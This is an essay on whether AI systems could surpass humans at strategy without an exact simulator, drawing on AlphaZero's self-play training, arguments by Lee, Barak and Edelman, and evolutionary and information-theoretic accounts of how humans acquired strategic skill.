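# Evolution and recorded history as the training behind human strategic skill

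## The simulator objection and the human example

Strategic skill is the ability to choose well when the result also depends on what other people choose, as it does in war, politics and business. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could come to exceed humans at it, and much of the dispute is about practice. Some programs now play chess and Go far better than any human, and the best known of them learned by playing millions of games in an exact simulator. Nobody has an exact simulator of war, so some writers conclude that success in games is poor evidence about strategy elsewhere. Others reply that humans came to dominate other species without a simulator to practise in. One response is that humans did have training, from natural selection and thousands of years of real conflict, but that it escapes notice because most of it happened before any living person was born. No single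 author seems to make the whole argument, parts of which come from computer scientists, anthropologists and historians of war.

### Learning by self-play

A simulator is an artificial copy of a task in which a learner can practise cheaply, quickly and repeatedly, with each result scored. Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, needs a simulator. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly through self-play, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program used it to reach expert level in the 1990s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

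AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in October 2017, is the clearest case. It plays Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable settings) that takes in a board position and returns a probability, p, for each possible move and an estimate, v, of who will win. Both the settings and the play were random at first.

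Training then went round a loop. To choose a move, the program ran 1,600 short look-aheads from the current position, favouring moves that the network rated highly and moves that it had seldom tried. This search gave a second and usually better set of move probabilities, π, from which the program picked. When the game ended, the rules of Go settled the winner, and the program recorded the result z as +1 or −1. It then adjusted the network's settings θ to reduce the quantity

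l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The second is large when its first guess at a move was far from the search's result. The third keeps the settings small, so that the network does not simply memorise old games. The adjusted network guided the search in the next 25,000 games, which were better, and was then trained on them. A new version took over the playing only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against the old one.

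Self-play also gives a player an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that when you discover some small thing, "your opponent immediately uses it against you".

It took a few months of work to extend the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general program that used nearly the same loop, with a draw scored as zero. The AlphaZero rows below use that preprint's figures.

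| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result in a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger network), Go | 29 million | about 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
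| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The chess figure works out to roughly 1,360 finished games a second, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It is hard to think of any human activity outside a computer that produces scored results that fast.

Copying experts would not have done as well. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate a large collection of human games. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

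The rulebook made all this possible. AlphaGo Zero's designers list everything they built into it, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The program used the rules to work out the position after each move and, at the end, who had won. The designers even had to change the scoring, because the ordinary Chinese, Japanese and Korean methods give no definite result if play stops before the players have settled their borders. In training they used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which always gives one. Go played on a server is the actual game, with nothing approximated.

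Exact rules and an unambiguous payoff seem to be enough for a program to beat experts, even without Go's other great convenience, that both players see the whole board. Poker has exact rules and an unambiguous payoff, but players can hide their cards. In January 2017 a program called Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in a form of poker where each side does so.

### No practice invasions

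Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, pointed out to Quanta Magazine in 2018 that these results were all limited to settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, added that a true model of an environment is very different from an estimated one, especially when the reality is complex.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the fullest statement of the simulator objection (the argument that superhuman game play depended on simulators and so is little guide to superhuman strategy in the real world). He had earlier argued that chess is special because a computer can look many moves ahead in it, and readers told him that this underrated programs such as AlphaZero. One of them, Isaac King, proposed that the real world also follows fixed rules, those of physics, so a computer could simulate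 it and learn there by self-play. Lee responded in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He grants that a simulation only has to be good enough for the skill to carry over, and that OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube largely in simulation. But he sees a problem with simulating tasks that involve other people.

Lee's test case is Waymo, the self-driving car company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee estimates that the simulated miles are about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. The cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they got confused by unusual traffic, struggled to follow a police officer's directions and carried no passengers on freeways without a safety driver. Lee says that simulating the officer properly would require simulating his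 brain.

The example supports Lee's argument less than he intended. Waymo has since opened freeways to its riders, and its cars crash much less often than people do, so they are already better than people at the part of driving that matters most. An imperfect simulator evidently slows progress without stopping it. But Waymo could check its simulator against tens of millions of real miles, and Lee's argument extends to strategy more because of this than because of the cars' failings.

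He gives the example of Xi Jinping wanting an AI system to plan an invasion of Taiwan. Programmers can model the strait, but they cannot deduce from first principles where Taiwan has put its troops, what weapons it has kept secret, how morale will hold on either side or whether the American public will want to intervene. Waymo found the errors in its simulator by driving on real roads, but China cannot run "practice invasions" to find the errors in its own. Unlike a chess program, which trains on the same game it will play, a program that wins simulated wars has therefore solved a different and probably easier problem than real war.

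Rocket simulators have a related problem, even though rockets involve far less human psychology. A simulator will reveal a design fault only if its makers included the relevant physics, and engineers who know to include it can usually avoid the fault without the simulator. Lee thinks simulation can be useful for both rockets and war. But he denies that self-play in a rough copy of the world can push a system far beyond human performance, because someone must first collect the data needed to make the copy accurate.

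Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the objection in terms of speed in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say self-driving cars improved through a cycle much like AlphaZero's, in which better software could handle more realistic roads, and driving on those roads produced data that improved the software further. The cycle took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so each round could be only somewhat larger than the last. They expect similar but stricter safety limits to slow progress wherever new knowledge would require experiments on people or organisations, as with drug testing or economic policy.

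Unlike Lee, who asks for a simulator and finds none, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that the world itself can provide the feedback loop, with real outcomes as scores. They object only that this loop is slow, which raises the question of what it could achieve if it ran for a very long time.

### Long plans in a chaotic world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make two arguments, only one of which is about training, though they are often read as making the same objection.

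Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, point out that a learner scored only at the end of a long series of steps may rarely get a useful score. If each step carries a probability ε of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is (1 − ε)^H. With ε at 1%, that is 37% for a hundred steps and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. A game can be reset to an earlier position to try another move, but a government that has started a war cannot go back and try something else. This argument complements Lee's by explaining a little more exactly what a simulator is for.

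Barak and Edelman's other argument would stand even if someone built the simulator, because a perfect simulator of a chaotic world would produce thousands of futures without showing which of them was coming. They claim that long-term strategy has diminishing returns to skill. The further ahead one tries to predict, the more the error grows, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, heavy computation beats simple methods over days and weeks, and then the advantage fades. Companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict, so elaborate plans with many branches should lose their value in the same way. They conclude that an AI engineer would be worth much more than an AI chief executive.

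They cite the test scores of Swedish army recruits as evidence. Men who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and future doctors about 1.2. They reason that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, the top scorers would get the top jobs.

We should not, I think, put much weight on those scores.

Boards choose chief executives for several qualities at once, and each added requirement lowers the average on any single quality. Comparisons among humans also cannot settle how useful an ability far outside the human range would be. The weather analogy has a problem too, because a strategist who cannot foresee the tenth year can still make a new plan every month and collect money, allies and information in the meantime. The claim of diminishing returns may still be true, but the chaos of the world alone does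 not establish it.

### Humans as a counterexample

The human counterexample is the reply that humans gained strategic dominance over other species without any simulator. It draws on a comparison common in writing on AI risk. Humans resemble chimpanzees but are much smarter, and humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on a discussion forum, recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, used the comparison in 2017 against the AI researcher François Chollet. Barak and Edelman find the same comparison behind the fear of losing control of AI, which supposes that AI systems would come to relate to humans as humans relate to other animals.

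The comparison was not made in response to Lee, but it can easily be used against him. If nobody could master open-ended strategy without millions of easily repeated, scored trials, then humans could not have mastered it. They plainly have, at least compared with other animals. Early hunters did not practice the same mammoth hunt a million times, resetting it after each attempt, so a simulator cannot be necessary.

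The human example counts against the strong claim that strategic superiority requires a simulator. It counts much less against the narrower claim that AlphaZero's success is no evidence of future strategic superiority, because humans did not acquire their strategic skill by AlphaZero's method. Lee could accept the human example and still ask what method humans used instead.

There are also doubts about the human example itself. One criticism in the forum essay is that it is a sample of one. A commenter on the essay quotes the writer David Chapman, who objects that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He attributes their power to technologies that began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture rather than any rise in innate intelligence. Barak and Edelman likewise suspect that the human talent for passing on knowledge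 matters more than the gap in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. If they are right, the humans who dominate other species have been trained by a great deal of other people's trial and error.

Go is a small example. Silver and colleagues remark at the end of their paper that people built up knowledge of the game from millions of games over thousands of years and distilled it into patterns, proverbs and books. A professional who has studied a few thousand games has in a sense inherited the lessons of the rest, which makes AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games seem less excessive.

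Three terms help to state the point generally. An outer loop is a slow process that shapes a learner across many lives or trials. A driving school runs one if it revises its course every year after looking at which former pupils had accidents. An inner loop is the fast learning that the learner does, as when a pupil finds out over a few lessons how hard to press the brake. A prior is what a learner brings to a task before having any experience of it. Someone who has cycled in traffic for years brings a useful prior to a first driving lesson, because they expect the door of a parked car to swing open. AlphaGo Zero had almost no prior beyond the shape and symmetry of the board.

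The evolutionary reply is that humans did have training. Natural selection and past conflict were a very long outer loop, and each person now begins the inner loop of a single life with a prior shaped by earlier lives. Sceptics can take this as a reason to stop counting humans as a counterexample, while their opponents can take it as a sign that real outcomes can replace a simulator, perhaps for AI systems too.

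## Whether evolution counts as a simulator, and what follows either way

Two arguments start from the evolutionary reply, or evolutionary rejoinder, and reach opposite conclusions about AI. A sceptic can use it to stop counting humans as a counterexample:

1. Game programs needed vast training to reach superhuman skill.
2. Humans are a counterexample to the simulator objection only if they gained their strategic skill without such training.
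3. Natural selection and thousands of years of conflict gave humans vast training.
4. Therefore humans are not a counterexample.

Call this the sceptical reading. The replacement reading uses the same history to argue that real outcomes can replace a simulator:

1. Natural selection and past conflict trained humans to be good strategists.
2. The training took place in the real world and not in a copy of it.
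3. Therefore a learner can gain strategic skill without a simulator.
4. Therefore AI systems could gain it from real outcomes too.

The meaning of "training" changes partway through the sceptical reading. The replacement reading is sound through its third line, but its last step leaves out what the training required. Comparing the different kinds of training makes both faults easier to see.

### What a trial costs

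Each of AlphaZero's 5,000 chips finished a game of Go about every 29 seconds, based on figures from Silver and colleagues. Natural selection can't go faster than people have children. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* gives generation times of 19 to 29 years for great apes and humans, with a median of about 25.

| | Go simulator | Natural selection | Recorded history | One human lifetime |
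|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | Chip time and electricity | A life | Lives and wealth, often on both sides | Anything from embarrassment to death |
| Speed | About 170 games a second | About 25 years a generation | Months to decades per war | Seconds for a quarrel, years for a career |
| Parallel trials | Thousands | Under 10 million people before farming | As many as there are rival states or firms | One |
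| Ability to restart | From any position, exactly | None | None | Rare outside games and drills |
| Fidelity | Complete | Complete, for the world of the time | Complete, for the world of the time | Complete |
| Clarity of the score | Win or loss, fixed by the rules | Surviving offspring, mixed up with luck and disease | Often disputed, with many causes | Clear in small matters, late and murky in large ones |

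Measured in lives, humans had much more practice than AlphaZero. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the demographers of the Population Reference Bureau, puts the number of humans ever born at about 117 billion, or roughly 5,600 for each of AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. (The figure is rough, because no population data exist for more than 99% of the human past.)

AlphaZero went through more rounds of revision than the human lineage has since it split from that of chimpanzees. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) dates their last common ancestor to about 6 million years ago, or about 240,000 generations. AlphaZero adjusted its network 700,000 times in 34 hours. The number of rounds matters because an improvement can only build on earlier ones, and a large population does not entirely make up for a small number of generations.

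Customs and technologies can change faster than genes. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 measured rates of cultural change with 283 biological ones and finds that culture changes faster per generation over every length of time. But a custom that changes quickly may be getting worse, and whether past conflict improved anything depends on the factor in the last row of the table.

The difficulty there is credit assignment, working out which of many decisions caused a success or a failure. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on slow and fast learning processes, illustrates it with a business whose owner learns only whether the firm has gone bankrupt. The owner has made millions or billions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them together, which isn't enough to tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a war abroad.

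A game program has the same difficulty, since a lost game does not show which move lost it. The program overcomes this by playing many games, which it can do easily. The essay describes a program that learned the video game Pong by treating every decision in a won game as good and every decision in a lost game as bad. If it wins 12 games out of 100, at 200 decisions a game, it rewards 2,400 decisions, including blunders, and discourages 17,600, including many sensible ones. Good decisions turn up slightly more often in wins, so the mislabeling averaged out over roughly 200,000 games, far more than the number of wars any state has fought.

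The real world has higher fidelity than a simulation. Lee complained in Understanding AI that nobody can hold practice invasions to check a simulated war against a real one. Our ancestors' fights were real, so they needed no such check. Shulman and Bostrom likewise note that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", whereas a programmer would need computing power to simulate one.

### Simulators and training of any kind

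Natural selection is not a simulator, because its trials happen in the real world and use a lot of resources. Simulators are useful because they avoid using those resources. In a video about evolution, Tim Tyler describes simulation as a way to run trials with fewer resources, so that progress is faster.

The sceptic therefore has to choose what "vast training" means. If it means practice in a simulator, the third premise is false, because humans had no such practice, and they remain a counterexample. If it means any long course of trial and error with real consequences, the third premise may well be true, but the sceptic is no longer defending Lee's position. The sceptic is now claiming only that superhuman strategy needs a great deal of training of some kind, which leaves open that an AI system could get it from the world.

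This weaker claim is still useful against anyone who cites humans to show that a sufficiently clever newcomer could master strategy with almost no experience. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about how slow real feedback is. A sceptic who uses the evolutionary rejoinder is in effect replacing Lee's objection with theirs.

Natural selection may also have produced good learners more than good strategists. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on how developers might build AI with human-level general abilities, compares human evolution with the training of a Pac-Man program. In this comparison, natural selection is the outer loop of the training, and the brain is the program it produces. But the brain keeps learning throughout life, which a finished Pac-Man program need not do.

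A mathematical model by Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, shows how this could happen. A child faces a series of tasks, and each failure carries some chance of immediate death. Let θ₀ be the state of the child's mind at birth, θₙ its state after n tasks, and L(θₙ) the logarithm of the chance of surviving the next one. The child's fitness F then satisfies

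log F = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + …

with one term for each task of childhood. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying chances, so a child with a 90% chance of surviving each of the first ten tasks gets through them 35% of the time, and a child with a 99% chance gets through 90% of the time. The slower child might have ended up just as skilled. Selection still favours the faster one, because the sum covers the whole course of learning and not only its end. Grimmer derives the result that a line of descent under mutation and selection behaves like a noisy climb up this quantity, which is close to how programmers train neural networks.

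Experiments with artificial networks give the idea some support. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes networks that went through simulated natural selection combined with learning. Evolutionary conditioning alone left them performing about as well as an ordinary baseline, but further training could then bring them rapidly to the best performance. If human evolution worked the same way, it gave people a useful prior and left most of the strategy for them to learn. The sceptical reading would then explain why humans learn quickly, but each strategist would still have acquired the skill within one lifetime, mostly without a simulator.

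The amount of training is also easy to exaggerate. Grimmer estimates that a chain of parents and children going back 100,000 years, each hearing about 20,000 words a day, would have heard 730 billion words in all, and notes that the language model GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The totals are of similar size, but GPT-3's training used the tokens directly to adjust the network, while the words a mother hears do not alter the genes she passes on. At 25 years a generation, the chain has only 4,000 links, and selection could act on it only through who survived and had children. Likewise, a lifetime of feuds may affect selection only through a single result, reproductive success. How much strategic knowledge could accumulate this way is partly a question for genetics.

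### The price of learning from the world

One real case is enough for the replacement reading to show that a simulator is not strictly necessary, and humans may be that case. The reading's last step needs more support, because a process that worked for humans over hundreds of thousands of generations might not work for a newcomer who has ten years and a limited budget, and who would not be allowed to lose a war for practice.

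Shulman and Bostrom consider whether engineers could repeat evolution to produce intelligent machines. Giving the simulated creatures robot bodies would let them learn in the real world, but the important steps might then take millions of years. To estimate the computing power needed to run everything on computers instead, they take the world's 10¹⁹ insects, give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed each neuron was. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at about 10¹⁶. The estimate excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

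These figures are better read as an upper bound than as an estimate of what is required. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of that waste. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they have no good basis for choosing between these. A system trained only in strategy might likewise need a tiny fraction of the trials that human ancestors went through. Whether the replacement reading's conclusion has any practical importance depends on how small that fraction is, which the reading does not specify.

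Real outcomes can improve on self-play alone when they are easy to collect. *Adapting to the Real Problem* describes a system that learned the computer game Tron. Self-play supplied new players, some very good against people and others very bad. Self-play alone would not have improved the system beyond a certain point, but selecting players by their results against live humans brought it to expert level.

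That is a small-scale example of the replacement reading, because games against real opponents corrected what practice among copies had missed. But losing a game of Tron does no harm, and plenty of people are willing to play another. The example is a better guide to work with many small, quick results, perhaps pricing or routine bargaining, than to a one-time government decision.

### Inheriting the lessons

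A defender of the replacement reading can answer that evolution doesn't have to be repeated. Humans have already fought the wars and written about them, so an AI system trained on human records would start with the benefit of that experience. Whether present systems do is an empirical question, but the reply has some implications that don't depend on the answer.

The argument from inheritance depends on an extra premise, that the records contain the lessons. Part of human strategic skill may lie in the knowledge that readers bring to a text. A general's memoir might say that he retreated because his officers had lost heart, without explaining how he could tell, since any human reader knows roughly how frightened people behave. A learner without that prior knowledge would lack part of what makes the memoir useful to a human. Perhaps it could reconstruct the missing part from millions of other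 texts in which people are frightened, but the argument gives no reason to think that it could or could not.

Even if the records contain everything humans know, inheriting them brings a learner only up to the level of that knowledge. This could be above any one person's level, because nobody has read more than a small fraction of the records, and someone who combined all of them might notice things no specialist has. To go beyond the combined records, though, the learner would eventually have to test its new ideas with either a simulator or real outcomes, which have the drawbacks listed in the table. It would at least start from human knowledge rather than random play.

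Anyone who uses this reply accepts that humans owe their skill to long training, so they can no longer cite humans as proof that long training is unnecessary. They also accept that AI systems can receive the results of that training second-hand. If both are true, the sceptic is right that humans are no counterexample, but this no longer matters, because a lack of simulators would not keep AI systems from the benefit of training.

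### One success is weak evidence

Even a complete history of how humans became strategists would be a history of one success. Shulman and Bostrom explain why this is a problem for intelligence in general by comparing two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, such brains require extraordinary luck, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces them. Anyone able to ask which hypothesis is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would find the same successful ancestry in either case.

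Real-world training worked for our ancestors, but we can infer little from that about how reliably it works, because only a species that had reached something like our position of strategic dominance would be writing about how it got there. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer will see.

How much our own success tells us about evolution depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The Self-Sampling Assumption says you should reason as if you were a random member of a relevant group of observers. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so you should believe in heads with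 probability 100/101. In the case of evolution, if the relevant group is intelligent beings, all of them have successful ancestors on both hypotheses, so our own success favours neither.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see the room number, tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads, and seeing the number makes them equally likely again. By the same reasoning, someone who started out thinking Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, a ratio large enough to overwhelm almost any evidence for Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology this way.

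Those who prefer the Self-Sampling Assumption can look for successes that the selection effect does not guarantee. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use of their own, as did crows and elephants, and our existence did not depend on their doing so. Shulman's slides list the possible conclusions: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between these animals and humans, or the shared ancestor already had an unusually promising kind of brain. The absence of a second human-level species does not settle which is right, since humans may have prevented one from evolving by reaching that level first.

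Timing helps a little more. The economist Robin Hanson imagines that people each have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and that we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful runs, all the hard locks seem to take about equally long, so even one that needs a million years on average would appear to open in twenty minutes or less. But the time left at the end is usually about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next, so it gives a rough idea of how many hard locks there were. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, which allows for only a few hard steps in the whole history of life. In this model, at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

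That rules out a long run of lucky accidents in recent human evolution, but one could still have occurred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, and that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it perhaps moderate support. For the replacement reading, the human case still shows that strategic skill can come from real outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence that a learner with a different starting point would probably acquire it.

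### Four conditions for training by conflict

Both readings assume that past conflict trained people. That requires four conditions: conflict was frequent (exposure), skill affected the outcome (selection), people kept the lessons in genes, customs or writing (storage), and those lessons apply to today's problems (transfer). *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives similar requirements for individual expertise: repeated practice, quick feedback and objective outcomes in an unchanging environment. Storage matters more over many generations, because the people who learned the lessons die.

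If people seldom fought, and so had little exposure to conflict, the sceptical reading's claim that humans had vast training no longer holds. Neither does the replacement reading's account of how humans learned, but its third argument survives, because humans would have become good strategists with neither a simulator nor much ancestral practice. Evidence of a peaceful past would therefore help the replacement reading.

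Suppose fighting was common but numbers, disease and luck decided nearly all of it, so that selection for strategic skill failed. Sceptics could no longer say that conflict had trained humans, and would have to accept humans as a counterexample again. But the failure would still help the sceptics, because people would have learned almost nothing about strategy from thousands of years of real outcomes. That would be a good reason to doubt the last step of the replacement reading.

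Companies undergo selection but store few of its lessons. The same essay points out that firms vary and go bankrupt, as evolution requires, but cannot copy themselves, and a new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Lessons about strategy may likewise be stored poorly in one place and well in another. If genes hold few of them and books hold many, that supports the replacement reading, because an AI system can read the books. The sceptical reading is stronger if the lessons are mostly in genes, because humans then have a head start that a machine cannot get by reading.

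Skill may not transfer even between board games. AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. If what humans learned from raids and feuds is equally narrow, their success against other animals is poor evidence for any claim about modern war or business. Sceptics would then no longer need to explain away the human example.

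## How much strategic knowledge natural selection could store

Genes are the oldest place where lessons from past conflict could have been stored. Nobody can read strategic knowledge from a genome, so the evidence for how much genes hold comes from mathematics and experiments with artificial networks. It suggests that genes could hold some useful strategy but probably contribute more to how people learn it.

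### A slow loop that trains a fast one

An outer loop such as natural selection or the threat of bankruptcy scores only final results. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that this score, though rare and uninformative, is very hard to cheat. An inner loop learns from quicker signals that are less closely tied to the final result, such as a firm's daily number of users. The inner loop does most of the learning, but if it learns the wrong things, the outer loop eventually removes the firm or the animal.

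A short calculation shows how little a final result teaches. If one side was going to win with probability p, news of the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. News of an even contest carries one bit. If the stronger side wins 95% of such contests, the news carries only 0.29. A general who made a thousand decisions in that campaign has therefore learned, on average, about three ten-thousandths of a bit about each.

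Learners that can trace results back to decisions need far fewer trials. In experiments the essay cites, refined versions of the win-or-lose method that learned Pong needed a third to a tenth as many games as programs that evolved by selection alone. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a program that built a model of its surroundings succeeded in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods could struggle to do it in 10,000. But building such a model takes too much computing power for problems much harder than pole balancing.

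Natural selection can produce animals that trace consequences, although it cannot trace them itself. Jaderberg and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2018 to train a team of programs to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. The aim was to win matches, but it is hard to tell from a win which actions by which players helped. Each of the 30 agents therefore also received points during play, such as for flags, and learned from them by ordinary methods. The points were an imperfect guide, because an agent could collect plenty of them while its team lost. So after each set of matches, a second process replaced the agents that did badly with copies of those that did well, altering, among other things, how much each copy valued each kind of point.

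Selection in that program only had to pick out the immediate rewards that led to victory. The agents learned the rest themselves, including how to capture a flag.

Human emotions may be immediate rewards of this kind. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions partly serve as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thinks evolution hard-coded this role for emotions, mostly in our mammal ancestors, and that simple emotions remain useful in very different circumstances.

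A single patient, recalled from memory, is weak evidence. But if Sutskever is right, people may inherit some of their strategic knowledge as emotions that quickly score social events. Anger at a cheat or shame at backing down comes within seconds, long before anyone could know the effect on the number of grandchildren, so a person can learn a lot from a single quarrel. These scores can also mislead. Sutskever's example is hunger, which is a poor guide where food is plentiful, and the anger that once stopped a neighbour from stealing may likewise be a poor guide for a president with missiles.

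### Limits on the gain per generation

The same essay expresses doubt that selection works well on whole cultures, but genes are copied accurately enough for selection to work on them. Researchers have studied how much information genes can gain in a generation since the 1960s. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reviews the main results and proves a more general one.

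Kimura in 1961 and Worden in 1995 left chance out of their calculations and concluded that the information a population gains in each generation could not exceed the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. For example, if only the better-adapted half of each generation has children, the cost is one bit, so by their reasoning the population can gain at most one bit per generation. Later work, including MacKay's in 2003, showed that populations can exceed this limit, notably when sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations.

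To find a limit that allows for chance, Hledík and colleagues compare two sets of possible histories for the same population, one with selection and one without. The information D is larger the more the two sets differ:

D = Σ ψ(x) log₂[ψ(x)/φ(x)]

Here x is a possible state of the population, meaning the share of individuals with each genotype (each version of the genome). The probability of that state is ψ(x) with selection and φ(x) without it, and the sum runs over all possible states. D is zero if selection makes no difference. In a simple case, selection determines which letter appears at each of n positions in the DNA. This adds 2n bits, because there are four possible letters.

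Their limit on the increase in D from one generation to the next is

gain ≤ kN⟨C⟩

N is the number of individuals in the population. k is 1 if individuals reproduce alone, and 2 if each has two parents and selection affects which individuals become parents. C is the cost of selection,

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the average. The angle brackets mean an average over all the states the population might be in. When only half the population has children, that half has w = 2, so C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, as before.

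Apart from k, the new limit is N times the old one because chance can account for much of a gene variant's spread. A new variant that starts in one individual out of N has a 1/N chance of spreading to everyone even if it is useless. Selection can make its spread certain only by letting nobody but the carrier reproduce, and it then gains one bit of information for each bit of cost. Weak selection shifts the odds in the variant's favor while chance makes it more or less common, and it can gain up to N bits for each bit of cost.

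The benefit of weak selection is clearest when many genes affect one trait. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals in which 1,000 genes affected a trait. The better version of each gene became only slightly more common than expected by chance, so each gene held less than a tenth of a bit. Together, the genes shifted the trait a long way and held 88 bits, which required about a thousandth of a bit of selection per generation. An inherited tendency towards caution or aggression probably also depends on many genes, and selection could have produced it in the same way without an obvious effect on any single gene.

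The amount of information selection actually stores may be far below this limit. D describes the whole population, including its variation, and is always at least as large as the information in a typical genome, which is at least as large as the information about any particular trait. Some of the effect of strong selection is also only to make a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. Even in a well-adapted population, some selection is needed just to keep removing harmful mutations.

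When selection changes direction, it can undo earlier gains, and this may be a particular problem for strategy. Whether boldness is an advantage, for example, depends on how bold everyone else is. If boldness spreads until bold people mostly injure one another, selection may start to favour caution. Thousands of generations of conflict could therefore leave little lasting change.

### From the chimpanzee split to a video game

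Shulman and Bostrom's date for the split between humans and chimpanzees allows about 240,000 generations. As a rough low estimate, the early limit gives one bit per generation, on the generous assumption that only half of each generation had children. For a rough high estimate, an example from Hledík and colleagues has an effective population of 10,000, two parents and a cost of 0.03 bits, which gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

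For comparison, a network from Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, plays BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships. The network has 3.3 million adjustable numbers, which take up about 106 million bits at the common size of 32 bits each.

| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per generation | 1 | 600 |
| Total over 240,000 generations | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) | 144 million bits (18 megabytes) |
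| The same amount of plain text | About 5,000 words | About 3 million words |
| Compared with the BeamRider network | 0.2% of its size | 1.4 times its size |

Either total covers everything selection did in that time, including upright walking and resistance to disease, so the share for strategy is smaller. Both totals also leave out whatever the shared ancestor had before the split. Hledík and colleagues use their high rate to show that 10% of the human genome could in theory have filled with information in about a million generations, though they say this is unlikely to have happened.

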